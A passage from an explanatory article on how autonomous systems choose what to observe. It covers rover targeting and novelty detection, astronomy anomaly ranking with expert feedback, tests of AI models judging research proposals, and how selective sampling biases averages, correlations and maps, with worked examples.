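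Curiosity took the colour picture of the meteorites three sols after the grey one. At the time, the team spotted unexpected features like these in pictures sent to Earth and then followed them up, so the colour picture may exist only because someone had already noticed the meteorites. A rover working on its own would benefit from colour only if it routinely took colour pictures after a drive, before anyone knew whether there was anything to see.

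### Why noise always looks new

Compression errors are a mild form of a problem that researchers have studied for decades in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent be rewarded for reaching situations that its model of the world predicts badly. This works well in an orderly world, because the reward fades as the model improves, and the agent moves on. But no model can learn to predict random static, so an agent that comes across a television showing static can keep collecting reward by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

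Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in the same year, which was to reward improvement instead of error:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose a strange but regular pattern and a screen of static both start with a prediction error of 10. After some practice, the error for the pattern falls to 2, while the error for the static stays at 10. Under the original rule, the static is now five times as rewarding as the pattern. Under the new rule, the total reward so far is 8 for the pattern and 0 for the static.

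A single before-and-after comparison measures progress unreliably, and later methods used other approaches. One of the best known, random network distillation, rewards an agent when a network fails to match the output of a fixed, randomly generated network, which usually happens in unfamiliar situations. Noise can still attract the agent. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using this reward spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent using a goal-based method.

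Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the problem as still open and return to rewarding progress. They use a second network to estimate what the model's error would have been before its latest update. In one test, the agent could choose an action that replaced its view with random numbers. This noise reduced the share of the environment that their agent explored by 12 per cent, compared with 33 to 86 per cent for six other methods. With the noise, their agent explored 67 per cent of the environment and the best other method 61 per cent, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Without the noise, their agent explored less than the best other method (76.5 against 91 per cent).

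Bhaskara and Wang instead estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and reward only error above that level. They note that the remaining error includes anything the model lacks the capacity to learn, as well as true randomness. This is an advantage for training an agent efficiently, but it could be a serious fault in science, because the agent would stop being rewarded for studying a real phenomenon that was too complicated for its model.

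These remedies are also hard to apply to a rover that photographs a rock once and drives on, because a single picture gives no way to test whether practice would have reduced the error. A second picture would help with random sensor noise, which changes between pictures while the rock stays the same, but it might not help with merged outlines or compression errors, which could recur.

### New compared with what?

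Nearly every novelty score depends on a record of earlier observations, and someone has to decide where that record starts. Curiosity landed in 2012, but the data in the 2020 study began on sol 1343, in May 2016. For the first test, on sol 1347, the detectors had at most four sols of earlier targets to compare against, so they could have treated something the rover had seen many times as new. In the colour study, Kerner and colleagues typically used either all earlier images in the data set or a recent window, such as the last 20 sols. A vein last seen 30 sols ago would be new under the 20-sol window but familiar if all earlier images were included.

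Novelty scores also depend on whether the record contains everything the rover saw or only what it measured. The 2020 study used every target of at least 100 pixels that Rockster had outlined, including those nobody chose. Chemical novelty can be scored only for measured rocks, because only they have spectra. Suppose a rover passes 900 dark rocks and 100 pale ones but, following a preference for pale rock, measures 48 pale ones and two dark ones. Dark rocks make up 90 per cent of the rocks it passed but 4 per cent of the spectra. If their chemistry differs from that of the pale rocks, a detector working from the spectra would flag the most common rock in the area as rare. That mistake might help by sending the rover to measure more dark rocks, but the novelty score would depend more on the rover's past choices than on how rare the rocks are on Mars.

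Novelty detectors can also miss novel features when earlier discoveries are included in their training data. Genilotti and colleagues tested this by letting novel tiles make up 5 per cent of the training data. PatchCore, which stores examples of normal images and rates a new tile by its distance from the nearest one, fell from 0.80 to 0.40 on the Mars images (a score of 0.5 is no better than chance). It hardly changed on images of the Moon, and most of the other detectors lost little on Mars. One improved from 0.51 to 0.70 despite the worse training data, which suggests that chance played a part. If the researchers kept all 426 typical tiles, the training data contained only about 22 novel ones.

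Some loss is correct by the definition of novelty, because a second meteorite is less new than the first, but scientists would probably still want to measure it. Francis's list of novel targets includes veins from several sols, presumably because a vein is still worth measuring after the team has seen one.

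## Can a machine learn from scientists what is interesting?

Software can learn from about a hundred marked examples to show astronomers more of what they want to see, although some methods learn far better than others. The evidence is much weaker for research ideas. AI models have done little better than chance at predicting which proposals experienced researchers prefer, and the researchers often disagree with each other.

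Astronomers began collecting such marks because unusual objects are often boring. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by ALeRCE, one of the brokers that sort telescope alerts. Twelve experts examined the ten highest-ranked anomalies in each of 15 categories and found only seven of the 150 scientifically interesting. At Fink, another broker, the uninteresting anomalies have included asteroids and nearby stars that had moved since the telescope took its reference image.

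Whether an object is a nuisance can depend on what the astronomer is looking for. Every night since January 2023, Fink has sent experts the ten most anomalous alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California. In the first year these included 33 supernova candidates, 30 of them previously unreported. Of the 33, 29 ranked high because the survey had taken its reference image while the supernova was shining, so subtracting that image after the supernova faded left a negative source. Pruzhinskaya and colleagues count these objects as both discoveries and contaminants. An astronomer looking for explosions in progress would mark them as boring, but one compiling a supernova catalogue would want them.

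### Two ways to use an expert's mark

*Active anomaly detection* starts with the ranking from an ordinary novelty detector. An expert looks at the top object and marks it as interesting or not, the software adjusts the ranking, and the expert looks at the new top object. This continues until the expert's time runs out.

Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019), in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, brought a method called Active Anomaly Discovery to astronomy. It builds on the Isolation Forest, whose trees use random cuts to divide objects among small cells. An object's score is a weighted sum over all the cells in the forest:

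score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is zero unless the object is in that cell, and the weights w all start equal. If the expert confirms an anomaly, the weights don't change. If the expert rejects one, the software looks for new weights that put the confirmed anomalies above a cutoff and the rejected objects below it, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights. Other objects that share cells with a rejected one tend to score lower too.

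Astronomaly, a program that Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, introduced, leaves the raw novelty score alone and multiplies it by a second number. The user marks some objects from 0 (boring) to 5 (very interesting), and a second model predicts the marks that the user would give to the rest. Then:

new score = raw score × tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(u))

u = 0.1 + 0.85 × (mark / 5)

δ = exp(d / d₀)

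Here d is an object's distance from the nearest marked object in feature space, and d₀ is the average of those distances. The function tanh approaches 1 as its input grows, and arctanh is its inverse. For an object the user has marked, d is zero and the formula reduces to the raw score times u.

Suppose an artefact has a raw score of 10 and a merging galaxy has 6, and each lies a quarter of the average distance from a marked object. If the predicted marks are 0 for the artefact and 5 for the galaxy, the artefact's score drops to 3.7 and the galaxy's only to 5.8, so the galaxy now ranks higher.

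The effect fades quickly with distance. At the average distance, a predicted mark of 0 lowers the score by only 5 per cent. Lochner and Bassett wanted this because an unfamiliar object should keep its raw score until someone has looked at it, but an unfamiliar kind of artefact also keeps its score.

The multiplier also never exceeds 1, so a good mark can't raise an object's score, and the object moves up the ranking only when other objects' scores fall. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) describes a case where this matters. When a neural network supplied the features, galaxies that volunteers had called odd formed tidy clusters deep among the ordinary ones, where a novelty detector would not find them. Protege, a later version of Astronomaly, therefore drops the novelty score and predicts interest directly from the marks.

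### More finds, but fewer kinds

Ishida and colleagues tested Active Anomaly Discovery on 7,223 simulated light curves (records of brightness over time) and 1,999 real ones from a supernova catalogue. For the simulated data, the computer supplied the marks. For the real data, two supernova experts who had not helped develop the method investigated each candidate.

| Anomalies found | Random choice | Isolation Forest | Active Anomaly Discovery |
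| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated data, 145 candidates | 3 | 11 | 117 |
| Real data, 40 candidates | 2 | 6 | 11 |

The simulated result is impressive, but 112 of the 117 anomalies the method found were pair-instability supernovae, which the researchers had included to represent new physics. That type made up only two-thirds of the planted anomalies. The method found five microlensing events, in which gravity magnifies a star's light, while the unassisted forest found seven. The method found none of the 47 supernovae of a faint, red type called 91bg, although the computer would have marked those as anomalies too.

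The lists from the real data differ in a similar way, with only one object appearing in both. Five of the 11 anomalies that Active Anomaly Discovery found were 91bg-like supernovae. The unassisted forest found six anomalies, including three superluminous supernovae, which are at least ten times as bright as normal ones. Active Anomaly Discovery found none of these three among its 40 candidates, and one of its 11 anomalies looked strange only because of bad measurements in the catalogue. Feedback still produced more anomalies for the same effort, but an astronomer who cared most about superluminous supernovae would have done better without it.

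Lochner and Bassett tested Astronomaly on 61,578 galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, a project whose volunteers had said whether they saw anything odd about each galaxy. Lochner and Bassett turned the share of "yes" answers into marks for the 200 highest-ranked galaxies and re-ranked the rest. This roughly doubled the number of odd galaxies in the first 100. The volunteers' answers supplied the marks and were also used to score the results, so the test shows that the software learned the volunteers' taste, but not that professional astronomers would agree with it. Astronomaly has also led to a discovery that needed no such scoring, a ring-shaped radio source called SAURON that resembles no known object.

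### Same data, different discoveries

*Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) tested Astronomaly and Protege against PineForest, which discards the trees that do worst at separating interesting objects from ordinary ones and grows random replacements. The data were 430,431 light curves from the Zwicky survey and 283,354 galaxy images from Euclid, a European space telescope. Within each data set, all three methods used identical features and received 100 marks, one at a time. "Interesting" meant variable stars in the light curves and merging or disturbed galaxies in the images. The researchers then checked the next 100 recommendations without giving further feedback.

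| Objects found | Protege | PineForest | Astronomaly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variable stars, first 100 light curves | 83 | 78 | 38 |
| Variable stars, next 100 | 86 | 56 | 3 |
| Uncatalogued variable-star candidates in those 200 | 15 | 39 | 12 |
| Merging or disturbed galaxies, first 100 images | 19 | 70 | 29 |
| Merging or disturbed galaxies, next 100 | 22 | 43 | 23 |

Protege did best on light curves and worst on images. Even on light curves, the best method depends on the purpose. Protege found the most variable stars, but PineForest found more than twice as many uncatalogued ones.

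The comparison is not perfectly even, because PineForest used a different implementation of the Isolation Forest and so began from a different ranking. Sreejith and Nichol checked where each initial ranking placed 50 known RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star. The stars' median position was 57th for PineForest and 1,199th for the other two methods, so PineForest had a large head start on the light curves. On the images, it began slowly and then pulled ahead, which suggests that its use of feedback mattered there.

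Astronomaly and Protege did start from the same ranking, so comparing them gives cleaner evidence. In another experiment, the researchers supplied 15 other RR Lyrae stars as examples and then marked 100 more objects. The share of the 50 test stars in the top 100 rose from 4 to 96 per cent with Protege, but only from 4 to 6 per cent with Astronomaly.

This is probably because Astronomaly's formula lets artefacts unlike any that the user has marked keep nearly all of their raw score. Of its second hundred light curves, 97 were artefacts. The results from the images fit this explanation. The researchers had first removed 43,288 sources from the image data to get rid of artefacts and other contaminants, and Astronomaly found more of the target galaxies than Protege did.

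Extra marks didn't always help. PineForest found 70 merging or disturbed galaxies when it started with no marks, but 54 to 62 when it started with 100 marks from an earlier session. The study gives one count for each combination, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But on the light curves, the choice of method made far more difference than which session the starting marks came from.

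All of this affects what a catalogue can show. Only ten galaxies appeared in all three sets of 100 images. Depending on the software, an astronomer who had just one of the sets might conclude that 19 or 70 per cent of strange-looking galaxies are merging or disturbed. The astronomer could infer little about galaxies in general from either figure.

Sreejith and Nichol then combined two of the methods. Sreejith marked 1,800 Euclid images using Protege, gave those marks to PineForest, and inspected another 8,200. The search produced 799 unusual objects. After examining these more closely, the two researchers kept 202 ring galaxies and 29 gravitational lenses or candidate lenses, nine of which were missing from the published catalogues they searched. They call the results candidate samples rather than "complete or unbiased catalogues".

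They also kept 52 galaxies that look like jellyfish, with material trailing from one side. Scaling up by area, they estimate that Euclid's next data release would contain 1,500 to 1,600 if the selection works the same way. That condition is hard to meet, because a team using different software, or marking different objects as interesting, could find far more or far fewer in the same sky.

### Whose interest does the software learn?

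Fink collects ratings from followers of its public Telegram channel. By 27 January 2026, 31 volunteers had given about 1,500 thumbs up or down, and Pruzhinskaya and colleagues used these to retrain the ranking with Active Anomaly Discovery. Eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that dim as one passes in front of the other, were the only well-represented class that everyone marked as ordinary. After retraining, they moved down the ranking, and most dropped out of the top candidates.

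This shows that the software can learn a shared opinion. But the researchers measured the change on the same eclipsing binaries that the volunteers had marked, so the result doesn't show how well the retraining works on new ones. They also don't report whether the retrained ranking led to more discoveries. An eclipsing binary that behaves in a truly strange way might drop in the ranking with the others if it lands in the same cells of the forest.

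The volunteers disagreed on most other classes. Dwarf novae, stars that repeatedly flare up, were the largest class among both the objects marked anomalous and those marked ordinary. A model trained on the pooled marks will be a compromise that may suit neither group. Fink's developers plan to build a separate model for each expert instead. That should serve the experts better, but which objects get followed up would then depend on which experts use the system.

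The order in which people see objects also matters. Fink's volunteers see only alerts that already rank in the top ten, so nobody can tell the software when it has ranked something interesting 5,000th. In the supernova test by Ishida and colleagues, the first two candidates were the same with and without feedback. The lists differed from the third candidate onward, and each later mark depended on which candidates the earlier marks had brought up. Protege reduces this problem by showing the user some objects for which its predictions are uncertain.

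Lochner argues that Protege can learn "a somewhat more general sense of 'interesting'" and recommend objects its user would not have considered. The Euclid search gives this some support. It found gravitational lenses, although neither the features nor the starting ranking contained a definition of one. Sreejith, who marked the objects, at first classified four of the lenses as ring galaxies and so didn't immediately recognise the importance of what the software had brought up.

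Still, Sreejith was marking unusual shapes of every kind, and a lens is one. The search therefore shows that software can find objects its teacher didn't ask for but would accept. It doesn't show that the software can recognize a broader range of interesting objects than its teacher would. A more direct test would leave one class of object out of the marked examples and check whether it still rose in the ranking. In the simulation by Ishida and colleagues, no 91bg-like supernova reached the expert's list, so the simulation accidentally came close to this test, with a discouraging result.

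### Judging ideas instead of objects

An AI research agent has to choose between ideas, which it can't check with a measurement such as a spectrum. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers.

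To build the test, Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. After the discussions, agreement between people who had not talked to each other was 49 per cent. It reached 68 per cent only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. The benchmark keeps pairs where one confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart, and it counts that researcher's preference as the correct answer. So the 77 per cent describes agreement only on the clearest cases.

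With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored from 41 to 60 per cent. If the models' choices had been unrelated to the researchers' preferences and to each other, the best model would still have reached 60 per cent about half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't just lucky. The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is probably real, but the test is too small to rank the models.

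Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. With so few pairs, either model could be somewhat better at the task than its score suggests.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Giving too much weight to the question may be easier to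 fix than a general lack of judgement.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The humans had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes to discuss it, which supports the objection in their case. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test also doesn't show whether the preferred ones would have led to better research. A model could therefore disagree with these ten people and still have good ideas.

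*IdeaTaste* (2026) replaces the panel of judges with a research community. AI agents read the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those fields published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the human papers. The agents were better at finding a community's research directions than at turning them into the specific approaches it later pursued. This test is much larger than TASTE and doesn't depend on a few people's quick opinions. But what a community publishes also reflects its funding, equipment and fashions, and a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against the agent that proposed it.

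## How does selective observation distort the conclusions drawn from it?

Even software that had learned a scientist's taste perfectly would produce a record of interesting things, and interesting rocks, for example, may differ a good deal from ordinary ones. How much this matters depends on what later researchers want to estimate, because selection ruins some estimates but doesn't affect others. For the simplest estimate, an average, a short formula gives the size of the error.

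### How far off is the average?

Suppose a region has N rocks. Each contains an amount x of some element and has an inclusion probability π. A rock with twice the inclusion probability turns up in the record twice as often, so the expected average of the measured rocks counts each x in proportion to its π:

expected sample mean = average of (π × x) / average of π

Both averages run over all N rocks, including those the rover never measures. The bias is the difference between this and the true mean:

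bias = average of (π × x) / average of π − average of x

bias = [average of (π × x) − average of π × average of x] / average of π

bias = Cov(π, x) / average of π

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is positive if the rover tends to measure rocks rich in the element, negative if it tends to avoid them, and zero if its choices have no linear relationship with the element. Because the covariance is divided by the average inclusion probability, the bias depends only on the rover's relative preferences. If the rover takes twice as many measurements with the same preferences, every π doubles, and the bias stays the same because the covariance and the average both double.

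The formula describes the average over many repeated surveys with a fixed number of measurements. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives a version that is exact for any single survey. It replaces π with 1 for each recorded member of the population and 0 for each unrecorded one.

In Curiosity's first year with AEGIS, preferred material made up about 24 per cent of the ground and 93 per cent of the AEGIS targets. In a hypothetical example with the same shares, the ground has 1,000 rocks and the rover measures 100. Every preferred rock contains 10 units of the element, and every other rock contains 4.

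| | Preferred rock | Other rock | All rock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocks on the ground | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Rocks measured | 93 | 7 | 100 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.388 | 0.009 | 0.100 (average) |
| Units of the element | 10 | 4 | 5.44 (true mean) |

The true mean is 0.24 × 10 + 0.76 × 4 = 5.44, but the sample mean is 0.93 × 10 + 0.07 × 4 = 9.58, a bias of 4.14 units. The formula gives the same result. The average of π × x is 0.958, so the covariance is 0.958 − 0.1 × 5.44 = 0.414, and dividing by 0.1 gives 4.14.

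The error is so large that measuring one rock at random would usually give a better estimate than the 100 selected measurements. The rover would have a 76 per cent chance of picking an ordinary rock with 4 units, which is only 1.44 away from the truth.

Taking more measurements makes the wrong answer look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 100 measurements, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9.28 to 9.88. With 200, it narrows to between 9.37 and 9.79, which is still far from 5.44.

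Even a weak preference can distort conclusions about a large population. Using a survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, an estimate of Trump's share based on answers from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

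The 100 rock measurements alone would not show that the rover's preference had skewed the sample. A rover with no preference would record the same 93 and 7 on ground where 93 per cent of the rock was the preferred kind. To tell the two cases apart, someone needs information from outside the sample, such as the expected rate for blind targets.

The bias also depends on which quantity is being estimated from the data. If a second element were equally abundant in both kinds of rock, its covariance with π would be zero, and the same 100 measurements would estimate its average well.

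### Correlations that selection creates

A selected sample can distort the relationship between two things as well as their averages, though researchers often expect only the averages to be wrong. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues against this assumption in large health studies, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose veins and layering each occur in 20 per cent of rocks, independently of each other. A rover observes any rock that has at least one of these traits.

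| Rocks | On the ground | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veins and layers | 40 | 40 |
| Veins only | 160 | 160 |
| Layers only | 160 | 160 |
| Neither | 640 | 0 |

On the ground, 20 per cent of rocks have layers, whether or not they have veins. In the record, 40 of the 200 rocks with veins have layers, which is still 20 per cent. But all 160 recorded rocks without veins have layers, because the rover would otherwise have ignored them. The correlation between the two traits is zero on the ground but −0.8 in the record, so a geologist working from the record might wrongly conclude that whatever forms veins destroys layers.

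Statisticians call this *collider bias*, or Berkson's paradox. *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* reports that Berkson found a negative association between diabetes and gallbladder inflammation among hospital patients. Each condition makes a hospital stay more likely, so a patient without one is more likely to be there because of the other.

If the rover also recorded a few rocks with neither trait, the false correlation would weaken but not disappear. If it recorded one in ten of them, 71 per cent of the recorded rocks without veins would have layers, instead of all of them. If the rover selected for veins alone and also recorded some rocks without veins, the share with layers would be accurate both for rocks with veins and for rocks without them.

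On the Curiosity rover, AEGIS scores each rock by adding up several weighted features, so a rock can rank first by being very bright or by being large and fairly bright. If the team gave weight to both features, brightness and size would tend to be negatively correlated among the chosen rocks, even if they were unrelated among all the rocks present. Novelty detectors could have a similar effect, since a rock can score highly for an odd shape or an odd brightness.

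### Maps of places that someone chose to measure

To map a quantity, researchers estimate it everywhere from measurements at a limited number of places. In *Geostatistical inference under preferential sampling*, Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010) examine the effects of *preferential sampling*, in which the choice of places depends on the quantity being measured, as when a mining company drills where it expects rich ore.

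Their model starts with an unknown field S(x), which is the amount by which the quantity at place x lies above or below its overall mean μ. The field varies smoothly from place to place, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The density of measurements at each place is:

λ(x) = exp(α + βS(x))

Each measurement equals μ + S(x) plus a random error. The parameter α sets the overall number of measurements, and β sets how strongly the choice of places depends on S(x). When β is zero, every place is equally likely to be measured. When β is 2, a place one unit above the mean gets about 7.4 times as many measurements as a place at the mean.

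Substituting this density for π in the bias formula shows that the expected average at the measured places is too high by βσ². If β and σ² are both 1, the expected average is one unit too high, which is one standard deviation of the field.

The usual way to fill in such a map is kriging, which estimates each unmeasured place from the measurements around it and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Far from any measurement, it falls back on the estimated overall mean. Preferential sampling with a positive β leaves areas with low values almost unmeasured, so kriging fills them in using a mean that is too high.

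Diggle and colleagues simulated this 500 times, with 100 measurements each time, a true mean of 4 and a β of 2. At a test point near the centre of the map, the estimate was on average about one unit too high. With randomly placed measurements, the average error was close to zero. Clustering the measurements just as much, but in places unrelated to the field, removed the bias, although the typical error was still about twice that of random placement. Clustering by itself makes a map less precise, and the bias comes from the link between where the clusters are and the values being measured.

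The distortion grows with the strength of the preference. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (da Silva and Contreras Montenegro, 2021) reports that in one set of simulated maps, the typical kriging error rose from 0.75 at β = 0 to 0.97 at β = 1 and 1.28 at β = 2, where β measures the strength of the preference.

Sampling can be preferential even when nobody aims for high or low values. Watson (2020), in *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling*, cites a case in which elephant seals carrying temperature sensors through the Southern Indian Ocean preferred cooler water, which biased the maps of sea temperature. Kim, Calhoun and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data*, studied about 10,000 home weather stations in North Carolina. People tend to install these stations in wealthier, cooler neighbourhoods, so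 ordinary maps understate the heat in poorer ones. When the researchers modelled this preference, the maps' average correlation with independent afternoon readings in four cities rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is still only moderate agreement.

It can be hard to tell even whether a sample favours high or low values. In 1997, researchers measured lead in moss at 63 irregularly spaced sites in Galicia, in northern Spain. In 2000, they used 132 sites on a nearly regular grid. The average fell from 4.7 to 2.2 micrograms per gram, which could mean that pollution had fallen or that the first survey had favoured polluted places.

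Diggle and colleagues fitted both surveys together, allowed the true mean to change between them, and estimated β for 1997 at −2.2. The negative value means that the first survey favoured places with less lead, although its sites were concentrated in the more industrial north. If they had assumed that the true mean stayed the same, β would have been positive. They chose the negative estimate partly because the 1997 readings were lower in the densely sampled north than in the thinly sampled south. Accounting for the preferential sampling raised the highest value on the 1997 map from 6.0 to 7.7. Without the second survey, their estimate of β would have been much less certain.

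Some results remain valid under preferential sampling. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, prove that in a broader version of this model, ordinary regression still gives the right slopes and only the intercept shifts. For example, if iron content rises by two units for each step in some known property of the ground, favoring iron-rich places raises the fitted line without changing its slope. They also show that researchers can recover how quickly the field varies with distance, although Diggle and colleagues had found estimates of this badly biased in their simulations. The two results are probably compatible, because the proof concerns an ever larger region, whereas the simulations used a small square in which the measurements clustered around a few peaks.

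This is consistent with the veins and layers example because the selection rules differ. In an exponential formula like this one, preferences for two independent properties multiply, so having one property doesn't make up for lacking the other. It does under an either-or rule or a rule that always takes the rock with the highest total score. Lu and colleagues' result therefore offers little reassurance about a rover that selects rocks this way.

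In *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, Zidek (2015) doubts that the exponential formula describes human choices well either, because committees also weigh guidelines and the distance to highways.

### Which questions survive selection

Selection can distort averages, abundances and correlations, because all of them depend on how the record compares with the population. It can also weaken claims that something is absent. Suppose a mineral occurs in 10 per cent of the non-preferred rocks in the earlier example and nowhere else. Only seven of the rover's 100 measurements are of non-preferred rocks, so it has a 48 per cent chance of missing the mineral. With 100 random measurements, that chance would be less than 1 in 2,000. Finding none of the mineral in 100 measurements is therefore strong evidence of absence if the rocks were chosen at random, but little evidence if the rover chose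 them by preference.

Records that contain only finds are even harder to interpret. *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data and for fusion of presence/absence data* (Gelfand and Shirota, 2019) contrasts plant surveys, in which people visit set places and note whether a species is there, with collections of chance sightings. The sightings show where people have recorded the species relatively often, but they don't give the probability that it grows at a particular place, because they don't include visits where the species wasn't found.

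Selection does not weaken evidence that something exists. The silica-rich rock that AEGIS chose at Jezero is evidence of ancient hot water there, even if the rock is unusual and regardless of how the rover picked it. Selection also makes rare finds more likely if the rule favours the rocks that contain them. If a mineral occurs in 5 per cent of preferred rocks and in no others, 100 random measurements would find it about once, while 100 measurements by the rover in the example would find it four or five times. The rover's results would still overstate how common the mineral is on the ground.

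Selective observation can also help test a specific hypothesis. If a team wants to know whether water altered the pale bedrock, measurements of dark loose rocks are mostly a distraction. In the example, the rover's average for preferred rock is also correct, at 10 units, because its choices within that group are unrelated to how much of the element the rocks contain. If it favoured the palest preferred rocks and those contained more of the element, this average would be wrong too. The team therefore has to check that the selection rule doesn't favour the result the hypothesis predicts.

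Geneticists make a similar distinction when they study people who became ill despite a low inherited risk. According to *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation*, studying these groups can make discovery more efficient, but researchers shouldn't automatically treat associations within them as unbiased causal effects.

### When the rule learns from its own choices

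If software updates its selection rule using the data that the rule selected, an early mistake can become permanent.

Suppose a rover wants to find rocks with unusual chemistry. Nobody knows that 40 per cent of pale rocks and 50 per cent of dark rocks have it. The rover starts by measuring four of each and finds two unusual pale rocks and one unusual dark one. Four dark rocks would include at most one unusual rock 31 per cent of the time, so this result isn't rare. The rover estimates the rate for each kind as (finds + 1) / (measurements + 2), and from then on it always measures the kind with the higher estimate. The table assumes that exactly 40 per cent of the later pale rocks are unusual, and gives each estimate with its standard deviation.

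| | Pale rocks measured | Estimate for pale | Dark rocks measured | Estimate for dark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 50% ± 19 | 4 | 33% ± 18 |
| After 10 more | 14 | 44% ± 12 | 4 | 33% ± 18 |
| After 100 more | 104 | 41% ± 5 | 4 | 33% ± 18 |

Further measurements corrected the rover's initial overestimate for pale rocks, but its underestimate for dark rocks remained because it never measured another one. A rule of this kind therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. After 100 more measurements, the rover has found 40 unusual rocks, whereas it would have found about 50 by measuring dark rocks. Its record also seems to support its choice, since it shows a well-measured rate of 41 per cent for pale rocks and a doubtful 33 per cent for dark ones.

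AEGIS doesn't update its own profile, so on Mars any such feedback loop would have to involve the people who set the profile. Active anomaly detection does update its ranking, which may be why feedback in the simulation by Ishida and colleagues brought up mostly one type of supernova and never the faint, red ones.

Human institutions can behave in a similar way. Zidek reports that administrators left to themselves place pollution monitors preferentially. In one case, correcting for this greatly reduced both the estimated average pollution in some years and the number of sites that appeared to break the rules.

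The loop depends on what the rule rewards. *MoistureMapper* (2025) describes a soil-moisture robot whose baseline rule is to measure wherever its prediction is most uncertain. In the example, a rover using that rule would have turned to dark rocks after measuring only one more pale rock. But if its model treated pale and dark rocks as one kind, more measurements of pale rocks would also lower its uncertainty about dark rocks.

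## Can the distortion be prevented or corrected?

Researchers can correct an average from a selected sample if every member of the population had some chance of being selected and they know what that chance was. The correction makes the estimate less precise, often much less. A mission can reduce this loss by assigning a small share of its observations to random targets, but it has to do so before it collects the data.

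### Counting each rock by its chance of selection

In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general remedy for unequal selection, *inverse-probability weighting*. It divides each measured value x by its inclusion probability π:

estimated mean = (sum of x / π over the measured rocks) / N

A rock with a 1 in 100 chance of selection turns up in one survey out of 100, but it counts as 100 rocks when it does. Over many surveys it counts once on average, like every other rock, so the bias disappears.

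In the example of 1,000 rocks, 240 were of the preferred kind, but they accounted for 93 of the rover's 100 measurements. Each measured preferred rock should therefore count as 240/93, or about 2.6 rocks, and each measured ordinary rock as 760/7, or about 109. The weighted total is 2,400 units from the preferred rocks plus 3,040 from the ordinary ones. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true mean of 5.44, whereas the plain average was 9.58.

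The answer is exact only because all the invented rocks of each kind are identical. On real ground they would vary, and seven ordinary rocks would be standing in for 760. The *effective sample size* is the number of simple random observations that would give the same precision as a weighted sample. The usual approximation is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here it comes to 1,000² / (93 × 2.58² + 7 × 108.6²), or about 12, so the rover's 100 measurements estimate the average about as precisely as 12 random ones would. If the element varied within each kind with a standard deviation of 2 units, the weighted average would typically be off by about 0.6 units, still far less than the uncorrected error of 4.14.

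Finding the probabilities is usually the hard part. Vedensky, Parker and Holan (2022), in *A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling*, point out that surveys of people normally come with weights from a known design, while spatial data rarely do. The rock example avoids this problem by using the known shares of the two kinds of rock, a method called post-stratification. On Mars, blind targets could supply those shares, which wouldn't have to be exact. If researchers thought preferred rock covered 30 per cent of the ground when it really covered 24, their estimate would be 5.80, an error of only 0.36.

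### Rocks that no weight can recover

Suppose instead that the rover always takes the top-ranked rocks and measures 100 preferred ones, which leaves no ordinary rock to weight.

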